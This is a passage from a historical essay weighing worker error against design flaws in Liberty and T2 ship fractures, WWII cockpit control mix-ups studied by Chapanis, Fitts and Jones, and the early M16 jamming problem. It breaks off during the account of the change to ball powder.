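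The *Schenectady* broke on a calm night. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from a British welding research organisation, gives the air temperature as about −3°C and the water temperature as 4°C. The calculated stress in the deck was 68 newtons per square millimetre, roughly a third of the stress at which ordinary ship steel stretches permanently. Neither heavy seas nor bad seamanship could explain the break.

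The FBI ruled out sabotage the next day, and Rear Admiral Howard Vickery arrived to lead an investigation. Many of the yard's welders had never welded anything before the war. The Redmond Spokesman's retrospective column *The ship that suddenly broke in half* says that everyone first suspected faulty welding and that most people hoped it was the cause. This is a later writer's reading of the mood, but it is plausible because a yard can retrain welders more easily than it can replace a design. Time reported soon after the accident that nobody knew the cause.

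The first inquiry did not blame only the welders. According to TWI, the fracture began at a defective weld on the deck, where a design detail concentrated the stress. The investigating committee cited poor welding procedures as a contributing cause, but it also questioned whether steel acceptable in a riveted ship was good enough for a welded one. The American Bureau of Shipping, a private body that certifies ships as seaworthy, was harsher about the steel. Breitman (1943), in *Wartime Crimes of Big Business*, quotes the Bureau as calling the plate "brittle" and "more like cast iron than steel." Breitman was a Trotskyist writing against the steel companies, and he wrongly says the ship sank off the West Coast, but the quotation is consistent with the inquiry's doubts.

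Other people distrusted welding itself, however well it was done. Shipping men testified at a Senate hearing in New York in March 1944 that Liberty ships cracked at their welded seams, according to the Daily News' *Liberty Ships Praised Despite Welding Flaws* (1944). Senator Mon Wallgren approved of replacing the Liberty with the Victory ship, which had both riveted and welded plates. Admiral Land of the Maritime Commission, which ordered the ships, defended welding. He told the Truman Committee that riveted ships came home from every voyage with leaks and loose rivets, and were more likely to sink when torpedoed.

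A complaint about "welding" could therefore mean that the welder had done a bad job or that a welded hull was dangerous even when the welds were sound. A crack at a seam could support either complaint. The Liberty ship John P. Gaines, which broke in two off Alaska with the loss of 11 lives, is a clearer case because the crack ran straight through the plating rather than along the welds.

### Why cold steel snaps

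When warm steel is overloaded, it stretches and bends before it breaks, which absorbs a lot of energy. It can stretch because layers of its atoms slide past one another. In ordinary ship steel, this sliding becomes harder as the temperature falls, until the atoms pull apart more easily than they slide. The steel then breaks suddenly with almost no bending, which engineers call brittle fracture. The change happens over a range of temperatures, and in some wartime plate that range included ordinary winter weather.

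A notch makes brittle fracture much more likely. Stress that the missing metal would have carried concentrates around the end of the notch. For an elliptical hole across the direction of pull, the stress at the tip is σ(1 + 2√(a/ρ)), where σ is the average stress in the plate, a is half the length of the hole and ρ is the radius of its tip. With a round hole, a and ρ are equal and the stress is three times the average. If a is 100 times ρ, as in a narrow slit, the stress is 21 times the average. Warm steel stretches at the tip, which blunts the notch and spreads the load. Cold steel may crack there instead, and the new tip is just as sharp.

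The stress required to extend a crack also falls as the crack grows, in inverse proportion to the square root of its length, so a crack four times as long will spread at half the stress. This is how a ship under a light load could break across in an instant.

Shipbuilders had put notches into the hulls in several ways. The cargo hatches of a Liberty ship had square corners, and about half of the serious fractures in these ships started there. Openings cut in the deck for ladders were also notches, as were gaps or cracks inside bad welds.

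In a riveted hull, a crack that reaches the edge of a plate usually stops, because the next plate is a separate piece of metal. The Truman Committee compared a riveted hull to a patchwork quilt. Welding joins the plates into one continuous piece, so a crack can run from a hatch corner across the deck and down the side.

Engineers measure resistance to this kind of fracture with a notched-bar impact test, usually the Charpy test. They cut a V-shaped notch in a small steel bar, cool or heat it to a chosen temperature and break it with a swinging pendulum. The less energy the bar absorbs, the higher the pendulum swings on the far side. If a 20-kilogram hammer ends its swing 10 centimetres lower than it started, the bar has absorbed about 20 joules. Repeating the test at different temperatures shows where the steel turns brittle. Engineers usually credit Constance Tipper, a Cambridge metallurgist,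 with showing how strongly temperature affected whether ship plate tore or snapped.

TWI reports that Charpy impact test results for plates from damaged ships matched the way cracks had started, spread and stopped in them. By the early 1950s, engineers were using the temperature at which a test bar absorbed 20 joules as a rough lower limit for safe use, though they later found that some newer steels needed a threshold above 20 joules. The test was available during the war, but ship-plate specifications did not screen out steel that turned brittle in the cold.

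### The falsified steel tests

In March 1943 the Truman Committee heard that workers at the Irvin Works, a Pennsylvania mill owned by U.S. Steel's subsidiary Carnegie-Illinois, had been faking tests on steel plate for the Navy and the Maritime Commission. The trade magazine Steel (1943) printed the details. The mill's supervisor of inspection said it had been shipping badly flawed plates since at least July 1942, and that his superiors had told him to go easy on rejections. A general foreman estimated that about 5 per cent of the strength tests were fake. Two metallurgists admitted that staff had raised results by as much as 2,000 pounds when a piece came close to the required strength. The woman in charge of the chemical records said that the letter F in her book stood for "fake," and that she made up an analysis when the real one was missing or outside the limits.

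The company's president, J. Lester Perry, told the senators that "a few individuals" who honestly believed the steel was good had grown lax under the pressure of heavy production. Several employees said instead that they had acted on instructions, though the chief metallurgist denied giving any. According to Breitman, a federal grand jury refused to indict four employees but indicted the company. *Steel Company Charged*, in Papers Past, reports a second charge, that the company had destroyed records of its tests.

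Both prosecutions failed. In May 1944 Carnegie-Illinois Steel announced that a jury had acquitted it of falsely certifying plates and that the judge had directed an acquittal over the records. Perry added that no witness had ever testified that the company supplied defective plates, which is hard to reconcile with the inspection supervisor's signed statement. The acquittals don't cancel the metallurgists' admissions, but they do mean that nobody proved in court that bad plates had left the mill. The company had also brought an expert to the Senate hearing to deny that one of its plates broke the Schenectady. The Levin Center's later summary, *Portraits in Oversight*, still lists the sale of faulty steel by Carnegie-Illinois among the committee's findings.

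Honest testing would probably not have saved many ships. The tests at Irvin measured the plate's strength and chemistry, and plate could pass them and still snap in the cold. False chemical records might have hidden excess sulphur or phosphorus, which make steel more brittle, so the faking could have made some ships more likely to crack. But it does not explain why plate that met the specifications also broke.

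### What the welders and the yards did wrong

The yards needed far more welders than the country had, and one bad weld could start a major failure. The Truman Committee found that the yards hired experienced shipfitters who knew little about welding, or experienced welders who knew almost nothing about ships, and that the workforce as a whole learned on the job.

Managers made this worse by hurrying. A board of investigation that the Secretary of the Navy set up in April 1943 reported in June 1944 that early in the war there had been "general disregard by the yards of planned procedures and sequences" wherever these seemed to slow production. The committee also concluded that inspection had often been lax. The Maritime Commission's inspectors were poorly paid, too few of their chiefs were competent, and their superiors did not always support them. The welders who made the bad welds had little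 say over the pace, the procedures or the inspection.

The yards ignored their own procedures for the order of welding, but this mattered less than their critics supposed. Hot metal shrinks as it cools, so every weld pulls on the plates around it. It was safer to start in the middle of the ship and work outwards. Workers who started at the bow and stern had to force the last plates into place amidships, which left the hull under permanent tension. Many people suspected that this tension caused the fractures, but J. Lyell Wilson of the American Bureau of Shipping told the committee that it probably faded as a ship worked at sea, and the board's final report agreed that it contributed little. Defective welds did more damage because they acted as notches.

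The committee's fracture figures varied widely between yards, which at first seems like strong evidence against the workers. The committee counted 346 Liberty ships with fractures out of 1,655, or 20.9 per cent. The share was 6.9 per cent at the Permanente No. 1 yard in Richmond, California, 43.4 per cent at the California yard in Los Angeles and 52.6 per cent at a yard in Alabama that had delivered only 19 ships. All the yards built the same basic ship. The employer does not explain the difference, because Kaiser ran both Permanente No. 1 and the Oregon yard, where the share was 32.8 per cent.

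Workmanship may explain much of the difference between yards. But the committee warned that more of some yards' ships had sailed in cold, stormy waters, where the worst fractures happened. Some yards had also built ships with a modified structure, which allow a better comparison. The Delta yard in New Orleans built 32 Liberty ships as tankers, with extra bulkheads, and four of them cracked. Of its other 54 ships, 21 cracked. In Los Angeles, 7 of 30 tankers cracked, against 68 of the other 143 ships. At both yards the stiffer tankers cracked less than half as often as the other ships, though the same workforce built both. The tankers may have been newer or had easier voyages, but the comparison suggests that structure mattered a great deal.

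The committee counted more than 31 incidents for every 100 welded ships delivered by the end of June 1943, but 9.4 for every 100 delivered after that. Welders had become more skilled, but the newer ships had also spent less time at sea, and many of the design changes came in during the same months.

The crews who sailed the ships received less blame than the people who built them. Time reported in 1944 that Joseph Curran, president of a seamen's union, had told the committee that Liberties often had to run at full speed through huge seas to keep their place in a convoy, and that they came home with too little ballast. The committee accepted much of this. Even where rough handling contributed to a crack, the captain often had no choice, because he could not slow down in a convoy. More than 60 per cent of the reported incidents happened between December and March, when the seas were rough and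 the steel was cold.

### The final report of 1946

The board finished its work in July 1946, and the government printed its report as the U.S. Navy's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947). The members came from the Navy, the Coast Guard, the Maritime Commission and the American Bureau of Shipping. The last two had ordered or approved the ships, so they had a reason to blame the workers. They still criticised the design heavily, which makes the finding more credible.

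Writers give very different numbers for how many of the 4,694 welded merchant ships in the sample failed, but the numbers can all be right because they count different kinds of failure. TWI's figure of 970 is the number of ships with any fracture. UNC Charlotte gives 127 ships with a Class I fracture, the most serious category, which covered cracks that destroyed a ship or made it unsafe. Cushing (2016), in *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, gives 25, counting only ships whose main deck or bottom broke right across. Eight of those were lost at sea, and structural failures killed 26 people in all. Cushing was writing for the blog of a health company that Kaiser had founded, so he had a reason to prefer the smallest number.

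The board also classified 2,504 fractures that had occurred up to August 1945 by cause. UNC Charlotte cites the historian Christopher Tassava for the results. Faulty workmanship alone caused 25 per cent, and poor workmanship combined with inadequate design caused another 20 per cent. The remaining 55 per cent came from design so poor that perfect workmanship would have done little to prevent them. Better welding could therefore have prevented between 25 and 45 per cent of the fractures, depending on how many of the combined cases it would have stopped.

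Welders were probably responsible for a larger share of the fractures in T2 tankers than in Liberty ships, where a good welder could do little about a square hatch corner. TWI reports that half of the T2 fractures started in welds that were not near any awkward design feature, so the welder's work often determined whether a fracture started.

These percentages don't include steel as a separate category, although the board considered it an essential cause. Cushing quotes the board's first conclusion, that notches and "steel which was notch sensitive at operating temperatures" together caused the fractures. Bad welds and square corners were both notches, but many of them would have done no harm in tougher steel. The board also found that the existing specifications could not reliably exclude the dangerous steel, so mills could supply it, yards could weld it and inspectors could pass it without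 breaking any rules.

### Changing the ships

The yards began making changes before the final report. In August 1943, seven months after the Schenectady broke, they received instructions to round off the hatch corners. The Navy had taken far longer to repair its torpedo. Designers moved the ladder opening that had weakened the deck. They also separated the deck from the sides of the hull and rejoined the two with riveted angle bars, so that a crack in the deck would stop at the edge. From early 1944, workers cut slots in the decks of some ships and covered them with strips of plate, also to stop cracks. The board credited these changes and better work in the yards with ending the epidemic of fractures. UNC Charlotte reports that no ship with the anti-fracture devices failed during the war.

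Ships built of the old steel could still break. In December 1948 the tanker Capitan, built in an American yard during the war, broke apart off the US east coast as the air temperature dropped from 69°F to about 35°F in half a day. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, traced the fracture to small cracks near some welds at the top of the hull, where the ship had apparently bumped against a mooring post or something similar. In a covering letter, the government committee that had taken over the research wrote that the workmanship and design details met American standards, and that the steel had passed the usual tests of strength and ductility. The committee knew of nothing the crew could have done to foresee or prevent the break.

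Riveted barriers could only limit a crack, and they did not always do so. In February 1952 the T2 tankers Pendleton and Fort Mercer broke in two in the same storm off Cape Cod, killing 13 men, although both ships had the four barriers that the rules required. According to the Mariners' Museum's *Brittle Fracture*, the authorities then required four more. A New York yard fitted a new bow to the stern half of Fort Mercer and returned it to service as the San Jacinto, but twelve years later the ship split in two again. Steelmakers eventually provided a more reliable remedy, plate made for welding that had to meet a standard for notch toughness, but it came too late for the ships already at sea.

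## Pilots, cockpit controls and the B-26 in the Second World War

During the Second World War, some American pilots landed safely, then retracted the landing gear when they meant to raise the flaps. Unlike most of the submarine crews who complained about the Mark 14 torpedo, these pilots had made the error they were accused of. But it was a design-induced error, because in several types of aircraft the two controls were close together and felt much the same.

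Pilots almost certainly did move the wrong control, because many of them told psychologists they had. Later findings against pilots who died, such as those after the Osprey crash of 2000 and the Chinook crash of 1994, were made without any such admission from the pilots.

### The wheel and flap controls

Flaps are hinged panels along the back of the wing. Pilots lower them so that the aircraft can fly slowly enough to land, and raise them again after touchdown. The landing gear must stay down until the next take-off. Crews used both controls on every flight, but after touchdown only the flap control was safe to move.

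*The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) gives the standard account of Alphonse Chapanis's work on cockpit controls. In 1943 Lieutenant Chapanis was the only psychologist at Wright Field, the Army Air Forces' research centre in Ohio. His superiors asked him why pilots and copilots of the B-17 and B-25 bombers and the P-47 fighter so often raised the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. Chapanis saw that the two controls were side by side and in most cases were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. In the C-47 transport the controls were apart and worked quite differently, and its copilots never made this mistake.

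The C-47 comparison was the strongest part of his case. If carelessness or poor training explained the accidents, some C-47 crews should have raised their wheels by mistake too, since the same service had trained them. The comparison is imperfect because transport crews flew different missions and were perhaps less exhausted when they landed. But tiredness alone would not explain why copilots made this mistake in one aircraft and never in the other.

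Chapanis's remedy was to make the controls feel different. Mechanics fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the landing gear control and a small flap-shaped wedge to the end of the flap control. Psychologists call this shape coding. Pilots could now tell the controls apart by touch, and nobody had to rebuild the cockpit.

The B-17's cockpit was designed before the wartime rush. The aircraft first flew in July 1935, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *WWII Bomber Operational Considerations*, and even during the war designers had no standard for where to put controls or how to label them. The Army Air Forces later had to rush thousands of new pilots into these cockpits.

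### Whether the knobs stopped the accidents

Roscoe writes that pilots of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels after landing. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, says the confusion was "virtually eliminated" in the B-17. Neither says how many accidents happened before or after the change, or how many aircraft were modified. Roscoe says his history rests largely on his own recollections and letters from people of his generation. The accident has also changed in the retelling, as Roscoe says pilots retracted the wheels after landing, whereas Walsh and the Association for Psychological Science describe B-17s crashing as they landed.

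Some enthusiasts have checked the story against the aircraft. In *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, a discussion on an online forum, one participant cites Boeing's drawings to show that every B-17 from the E model onwards was built with a spring-loaded guard over the landing gear switch. Another, who flies in a surviving B-17G, says that its gear and flap switches have two light switches between them and no shaped knobs. The first participant, who looked only briefly at the other two types, thought confusion unlikely in the P-47, whose two levers have different ends and move at right angles, but quite possible in the B-25, where the levers are next to each other.

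These are amateur findings, and the participant who made most of them admits he looked only briefly at the P-47 and B-25. A restored bomber may not have all its wartime fittings. A guard also does not rule out the error, because a copilot who thinks his hand is on the right switch may lift the guard without thinking. But the guard does make the gear switch feel different, which was the purpose of the knobs. If he describes the drawings accurately, the B-17 is a poor example of the problem in 1943, unless the accidents happened in older models the Army was using for training.

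The B-17, the aircraft in the famous story, had the lowest accident rate of the three heavy bombers. Tillman (2011) gives it an average of 30 accidents per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 35 for the B-24 and 40 for the B-29. These averages cover accidents of every kind, so they cannot show whether one particular kind became rarer after 1943.

Even a fall in accidents would be hard to interpret, because other things were changing at the same time. Bohn (2013) describes how wartime air forces introduced checklists and tables of correct engine settings, and credits this "Standard Procedure Flying" with a major part in reducing accidents. The crew of the surviving B-17G uses such a procedure for the flap and gear switches. When the pilot calls for flaps or gear, the other pilot puts his fingers on the switch and names it, then moves it only after the first pilot has looked and confirmed it.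 A squadron that adopted a routine like this in the same month as the new knobs could not have told which had helped.

Chapanis made modest claims for the field soon after the war. The preface to *Lectures on Men and Machines* (Chapanis, Garner and colleagues, 1947) credits the psychologists and engineers who had worked on such problems during the war with continuing into peacetime, but says that much of their work "began too late to do any real good". The remark covers the whole field, not the knobs in particular.

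The later history of the knobs is better documented. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947), an official volume on the Army Air Forces' programme, has one chapter of experiments on coding control knobs and another on telling shapes apart by touch, so researchers were still working on the idea at the end of the war. Roscoe says that wheel-shaped and flap-shaped controls then became standard worldwide. One of the forum's participants had to have a landing gear switch machined with a wheel on it before a French military transport could qualify as a civil aircraft. The idea clearly won acceptance, but nobody seems to have published figures showing that it ended the accidents during the war.

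### The 460 errors with controls

Chapanis had studied one pair of controls. After the war, Paul Fitts, head of the new Psychology Branch at Wright Field, and Captain Richard Jones studied the errors pilots made throughout the cockpit. They reported in 1947 on 460 errors in using controls, and published a companion study of 270 errors in reading instruments.

Both studies used the critical-incident technique. According to Fitts (1949) in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, the researchers asked pilots to describe specific errors or difficulties in detail, then sorted and counted the answers. They kept pilots' general complaints about their cockpits for a separate report. In the instrument study, they asked each pilot to describe in detail an error he had made or had watched someone else make.

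The research began late in 1945. The researchers interviewed 50 pilots individually, giving each a list of seven questions a day or so beforehand and recording the answers on magnetic wire. They interviewed another 50 in groups of five to ten. They also sent out printed forms with three of the questions, and 524 came back from serving pilots and former pilots at universities. For the instrument study, they accepted only factual accounts from the pilot who had made the error or from an eyewitness, and they took all reports anonymously. Some submarine captains had falsified their records because they feared punishment, and anonymity gave the pilots less reason to do the same.

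The postwar newspaper article *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes* gives figures from an Air Force study. This is almost certainly the study on controls, since its types of error match those that Walsh lists. Half of the errors were substitutions, in which the pilot operated one control in place of another. In nearly a fifth, he moved the correct control too far, not far enough or too slowly, and in nearly another fifth he forgot to do something. In the rest, somewhat more than a tenth, he moved a control the wrong way, moved one by accident or could not reach one.

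Confusing the flap and wheel controls accounted for one error in eight, which would be 57 or 58 of the 460. Only the engine controls caused more errors, about a fifth of the total. Four handles controlled the fuel mixture, propeller pitch, fuel and supercharger. A pilot had to move them in that order to increase power and in reverse order to reduce it, but few aircraft had the handles arranged in that order.

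The flap errors are important evidence about the knobs, but pilots could describe an error from any year, so some may have happened before Chapanis began his work. The article also reports that the two controls were still in the same area in most aircraft, and that they sometimes had the same shape. The Army Air Forces had therefore not removed the problem from its aircraft in general, whether or not the knobs prevented errors in the aircraft that received them.

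Walsh reports that Fitts and Jones began from the idea that the design of controls, and their position in the cockpit, directly caused many accidents. Walsh also quotes their account of how organisations usually divided the work. Engineers dealt with accidents caused by faulty equipment, while those caused by pilots' errors went to the people in charge of selection, training and operations. Accidents attributed to pilots therefore went to departments that could not change the controls.

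They recommended changing the cockpit by putting controls in the same place in every aircraft, simplifying them, arranging them in the order of use and adding interlocks. An interlock blocks an action when it would be dangerous. On the landing gear, for instance, it could stop the wheels from folding while they are carrying the aircraft's weight. That is a stronger remedy than a shaped knob, because if the pilot moves the wrong lever, nothing happens.

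Robert V. Garrett, the chief pilot and a senior accident investigator of the Civil Aeronautics Board, told the newspaper that all cockpits should be alike, but that pilots should also train more. He suggested making some controls move vertically instead of horizontally, and putting a control's on/off indicator light inside its handle. Garrett was probably the Lieutenant Colonel R. V. Garrett whom Fitts thanks as a long-time advocate of a simpler, standard cockpit. If so, he already knew the psychologists' argument.

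### Misread instruments

Fitts and Jones (1947), in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, sorted the 270 instrument errors into nine types.

| Type of error | Accounts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading several pointers, or a pointer and a rotating dial | 48 | 18% | Altitude wrong by 1,000 feet |
| Reading an instrument in reverse | 47 | 17% | Steepening a bank while trying to level the wings |
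| Misunderstanding a signal | 37 | 14% | Confusing two warning lights |
| Being unable to see the markings properly | 37 | 14% | Bad lighting, dirt or vibration |
| Taking one instrument for another | 36 | 13% | Confusing the manifold pressure gauge with the tachometer |
| Trusting an instrument that was not working | 25 | 9% | Following a dead flight indicator |
| Misreading a scale | 15 | 6% | Reading an "8" that stood for 80 degrees as 8 |
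| Being misled by bodily sensations | 14 | 5% | Feeling a tilt that the instruments did not show |
| Forgetting to check an instrument | 11 | 4% | Not looking at the fuel gauge before take-off |

The most common mistake was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, which 36 pilots described. The instrument had to show heights up to about 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet, or some 2,000 readings, on a dial less than three inches across. It had three pointers, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet, and the pilot had to add up their readings. A pilot who read the large hundreds pointer carefully but only glanced at the thousands pointer could be wrong by 1,000 feet.

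Most of these pilots thought they were higher than they were. One B-29 pilot was practising night landings at a field 1,000 feet above sea level and flew the whole circuit 1,000 feet too low. With wheels and flaps down, he hit the ground short of the runway, bounced, kept flying and landed safely with a ruined nose wheel.

Instruments that showed part of the number through a small window had a different fault. The pointer on one airspeed indicator went round once for every 100 miles per hour, and a numbered dial behind the window showed the hundreds. Because the dial moved continuously instead of jumping at the end of each turn, the next number filled more of the window than the correct one well before the pointer had completed its circle. A tachometer with the same arrangement could appear to show 2,850 revolutions per minute when the correct reading was 1,850.

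The tachometer error caused one student pilot to come down in the sea. A generator had failed in his P-38 fighter, and the emergency procedure required him to set the propellers to 2,600 revolutions per minute while he still could. When he had to abandon his first landing, he opened the throttles but could not get enough power to pick up speed, and he hit the water a few hundred yards beyond the runway. Investigators found the propellers set for about 1,600. A report that recorded only the setting would have made it look as if he had not followed instructions, although he thought he had followed them exactly.

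The table's third row includes some errors involving the landing gear and flaps. In six cases, one crew member reached towards a control and another took the movement as a signal to retract the landing gear. In five more, a crew member confused two hand signals, such as those for raising the flaps and raising the gear. No change to the knobs would have prevented these errors, because the person who moved the gear lever had meant to move it. The crew had miscommunicated in a loud cockpit, and a clearer signal or a spoken check would have been a better remedy.

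Fitts and Jones concluded that good design should be able to eliminate most instrument-reading errors, but only after much more research on what people could read quickly. They listed several altimeter designs to test, including separate dials, a moving tape and a counter with digits. They also proposed studying whether pilots read instruments more reliably when everything in the cockpit moved in a consistent direction.

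### What the accounts could not show

Both studies gathered errors that people had noticed, remembered and chosen to describe, which affects the percentages. Only 187 of the 524 returned forms described an instrument error, a much lower proportion than described an error with controls. Fitts and Jones admitted that they could not tell whether pilots made fewer mistakes with instruments or often failed to notice or remember them. A pilot may never learn that he misread his altitude over flat country, whereas he usually finds out at once if he pulls the wrong lever.

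The accounts also leave out cases in which an error killed everyone who could have described it. The altimeter error was an obvious candidate, since pilots who made it usually believed they were higher than they were. In one account, a B-25 pilot took over from a copilot who was descending into the ground on a dark night. The pilot said the same mistake had killed plenty of others. If he was right, the 36 accounts understate the error's importance.

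Nobody counted the flights on which nothing went wrong, so the finding that half of all errors were substitutions describes only the errors collected, not how often pilots confused two controls per thousand flights. Fitts and Jones collected 125 instrument errors by first pilots and 48 by cadets, and correctly concluded that such errors were not confined to beginners. But the figures do not show that experience made no difference, because nobody knows how many hours the two groups had flown. The cadets may have made several times as many errors per hour.

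Fitts and Jones also started with an assumption, stated in their instrument report, that many so-called pilot errors were really due to the design of the instruments. When they questioned pilots about instruments, they did not ask about hangovers or poor teaching. They grouped errors mainly by what had happened between the pilot and the equipment. An investigator who expected to find bad pilots could probably have sorted many of the same accounts under inattention, haste and failure to follow procedure.

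Two years later Fitts described such surveys as ways of identifying problems rather than as controlled experiments. The altimeter accounts served that purpose well enough to justify testing other dial designs, which Walter Grether, a colleague at Wright Field, was already doing. Those tests were needed to find out how much safer a new dial would make flying.

The categories for control errors have held up better than those for instrument errors. In *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error*, Flach, Larish and Weinstein (1989) adapted the original questions to flying, driving and using computers. The control categories fitted all three fairly well, and drivers' errors closely resembled those of computer users. This makes it less likely that hurried training alone explains the wartime results, since few drivers in the 1980s had trained under wartime pressure.

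### When many people make the same error

If many trained people make the same mistake in the same place, the place is probably part of the cause. Carelessness should produce errors all around the cockpit, such as switching off a light, leaving a hatch open or setting the wrong radio frequency. When one pair of controls accounts for an eighth of all the errors that pilots describe, the obvious possible causes are the position and shape of those controls. The C-47's designers chose differently, which allows a comparison.

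Pilots may have confused the wheel and flap controls partly because they used them on every flight, which gave them more chances to make a mistake than they had with two switches they rarely touched. The consequences were also memorable, so pilots may have been more likely to report these errors. The fact that they make up an eighth of the accounts is therefore weaker evidence on its own than it first appears, and the comparison between aircraft is stronger evidence.

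When an error is rare, most pilots will never make it, even if all are equally prone to it. A commander therefore could not conclude that the pilots who raised the wheels on the ground were worse than the many who flew the same cockpit for years without doing so. Suppose that 1,000 pilots make 300 landings each, and that every pilot has a 1 in 2,000 chance of confusing the controls at each landing. The chance that a particular pilot never makes the error is (1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. About 860 of the pilots could truthfully say that the cockpit had given them no trouble, but the force would still have about 150 of these accidents.

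Counting repeated errors would test the objection. If all pilots were equally fallible, the same arithmetic implies that only about 7 per cent of those who made the mistake once would make it again in their 300 landings. If a careless minority were responsible, repeated errors would be much more common. But this test has a weakness, because a pilot who has dropped a bomber on its belly will presumably check the lever next time, and his commander may not assign him another bomber.

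According to the newspaper's summary of the Air Force study, some pilots made more errors than others. Fitts and Jones reported that practically all pilots sometimes made errors with cockpit controls, "regardless of experience or skill". This shows that no group was immune, but not that nearly all pilots had confused the wheels with the flaps or that all were equally likely to do so. A bad layout may cause trouble for a good pilot once in a career and for a poor one every year, and moving the controls apart would help both.

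Fitts's 1949 report includes a formula that shows how much of a system's error can come from the operator. If the errors of the machine and the operator are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. With a machine error of 10 and a human error of 50, the total is √(10² + 50²), or about 51. A perfect machine would reduce it only to 50, so refining the machine further would be wasted effort.

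That calculation could easily be used to blame the operator. The human error of 50 is the error people make with a particular dial or handle, and the same people might make an error of 20 with a better one. The formula shows where the error enters the system, but choosing between a new dial and a longer training course requires trying both.

Training and procedures can help prevent errors caused by poor design. The B-17G crew's routine of touching, naming and confirming a switch ought to prevent most confusions without any new parts. But it takes two people, and a P-47 pilot flew alone. Unlike a shaped knob, it also depends on the crew remembering to use it when they are tired or under fire, which is when they are most likely to confuse the controls.

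### The B-26, the B-29 and inexperienced crews

Some accidents depended much more on the pilot's skill. Chapanis and his colleagues explained that while aircraft were few, an air force could choose exceptional men to fly them, but the war required pilots in great numbers, so aircraft had to be designed for the pilots available. An aircraft that only an expert can land safely may be a good design for a small force of experts but a bad one for a mass air force.

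The American system for preparing crews was limited when the expansion began. According to *Combat Crew and Unit Training*, a chapter of the official history The Army Air Forces in World War II, the Air Corps in 1939 taught men to operate as a combat unit only within the combat groups themselves. New flying school graduates either filled places in existing groups or joined a few experienced men in starting new ones. The newspaper article reports that the Air Force lost more than half as many pilots in wartime training accidents as in combat.

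The B-29, the newest and most complex American bomber, shows how hard it is to divide the blame. Tillman writes that the first pilots of the 58th Bomb Wing were supposed to have 400 hours in multi-engine aircraft, but too few men did. Only a tenth had served overseas. The Army needed the bomber too urgently to ground it for safety. Its accident rate was a third higher than the B-17's. Inexperience surely contributed, but the rate combines the effects of the crews, the aircraft and the rush to get it into service.

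The B-26 Marauder appears in only 12 of the 270 accounts of misread instruments, compared with 32 for the B-25, another twin-engined bomber. Fitts and Jones thought the number of accounts for each aircraft roughly followed how much pilots had flown it. If so, B-26 pilots had no unusual trouble reading their instruments. The study provides very little evidence about whether they had trouble landing, because it counted misread instruments and left out pilots who had died.

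An investigator trying to learn how much pilots contributed to a bomber's accident record would need accident rates per flying hour for new and experienced pilots in the same model, and for similar pilots in a different one. If experienced pilots crashed the B-26 no more often than the B-25 while beginners crashed it far more often, longer training would be a sensible remedy, though a more forgiving aircraft might have saved the beginners sooner. If an air force lengthened training and altered the aircraft in the same months, and accidents then fell, nobody could tell how much each change had contributed. The same difficulty arose with the Liberty ships, where the welders improved while the design was changing.

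## The M16 rifle and the soldiers told to clean it

In 1966 American soldiers in Vietnam began to report that their new rifle, the M16, jammed too often. Army specialists investigated, found many dirty rifles, and blamed poor cleaning, much as the Bureau of Ordnance had blamed poor maintenance for its torpedo failures. Dirt did cause jams, but the Army had also changed the powder in the cartridges, issued a rifle whose chamber rusted easily, and sent many soldiers into combat without the tools or training to keep it clean.

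Much of the evidence comes from the U.S. Army itself. Its *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) drew on more than 3,500 documents and a survey in Vietnam. The panel was mostly Army staff officers reviewing their own service, so their criticisms of the Army carry more weight than their defences.

### How a spent case gets stuck

The M16 uses gas from each shot to load the next. When a cartridge fires, the pressure swells its brass case against the walls of the chamber, the rear part of the barrel. As the bullet travels up the barrel, some of the gas escapes through a small port and flows back along a tube to the bolt carrier. The gas drives the carrier backwards, which turns the bolt and unlocks it. By then the pressure should have dropped and the brass should have sprung back from the walls, so that a small hook on the bolt, the extractor, can pull the case out. A buffer stops the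 carrier, and a spring pushes it forward to load the next cartridge.

In a failure to extract, the case stays in the chamber because the hook slips off its rim or tears through it. The soldier cannot fire again until he gets the case out, usually by pushing a cleaning rod down the barrel from the muzzle. He may not have time to do this in a firefight, and without a rod he may not be able to get the case out at all. The panel called this the most difficult malfunction to clear. It considered several others, such as the bolt failing to close fully, nuisances that a soldier could quickly fix.

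### The new powder

Eugene Stoner of the Armalite company designed the M16, originally called the AR-15, in 1957 at an Army general's request. The Army kept the heavier M14 as its standard rifle, and in 1963 it planned to buy no more than 85,000 of Stoner's rifles, mainly for airborne troops and special forces. Because it expected a more advanced weapon to replace both, it did little formal testing of the M16 in 1963 and 1964. When American troops entered combat in 1965 and asked for more firepower, there was no time to test the rifle thoroughly. In December 1965 the Army agreed to arm its main combat battalions in Vietnam with the M16.

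By then the Army had changed the powder in the ammunition. The early cartridges used a Du Pont powder with tubular grains. The Army required a muzzle velocity of 3,250 feet per second, give or take 40, at a chamber pressure of no more than 52,000 pounds per square inch, and Du Pont said it could not meet both limits. In January 1964 the officer managing the rifle project reported difficulty finding a manufacturer for even the first million of the 150 million rounds he needed that year. The Army then tested alternatives and by June had approved a powder from Olin Mathieson called ball powder, after its roughly spherical grains.

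The Army might instead have accepted a slightly slower bullet. Its Frankford Arsenal had reported in June 1963 that a better-shaped bullet could leave the barrel 50 feet per second slower than the existing one and still be faster at 100 yards and beyond. But that bullet would have required new barrels, and the project manager cancelled further tests of it in April 1964.

The 1964 powder tests left out the cyclic rate, which is how fast the rifle fires on automatic. Frankford later found that ball powder produced lower pressure in the chamber than the tubular powder did, but higher pressure at the gas port. The gas therefore pushed the bolt carrier harder. The rifle was designed to fire at most 850 rounds a minute, but it approached 960 in the Army's large small-arms trials of 1965 and 1966. At that speed, the carrier could bounce as it closed and keep the cartridge from firing. Frankford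 also found that ball powder left more fouling, the residue of burnt powder, in the rifle.

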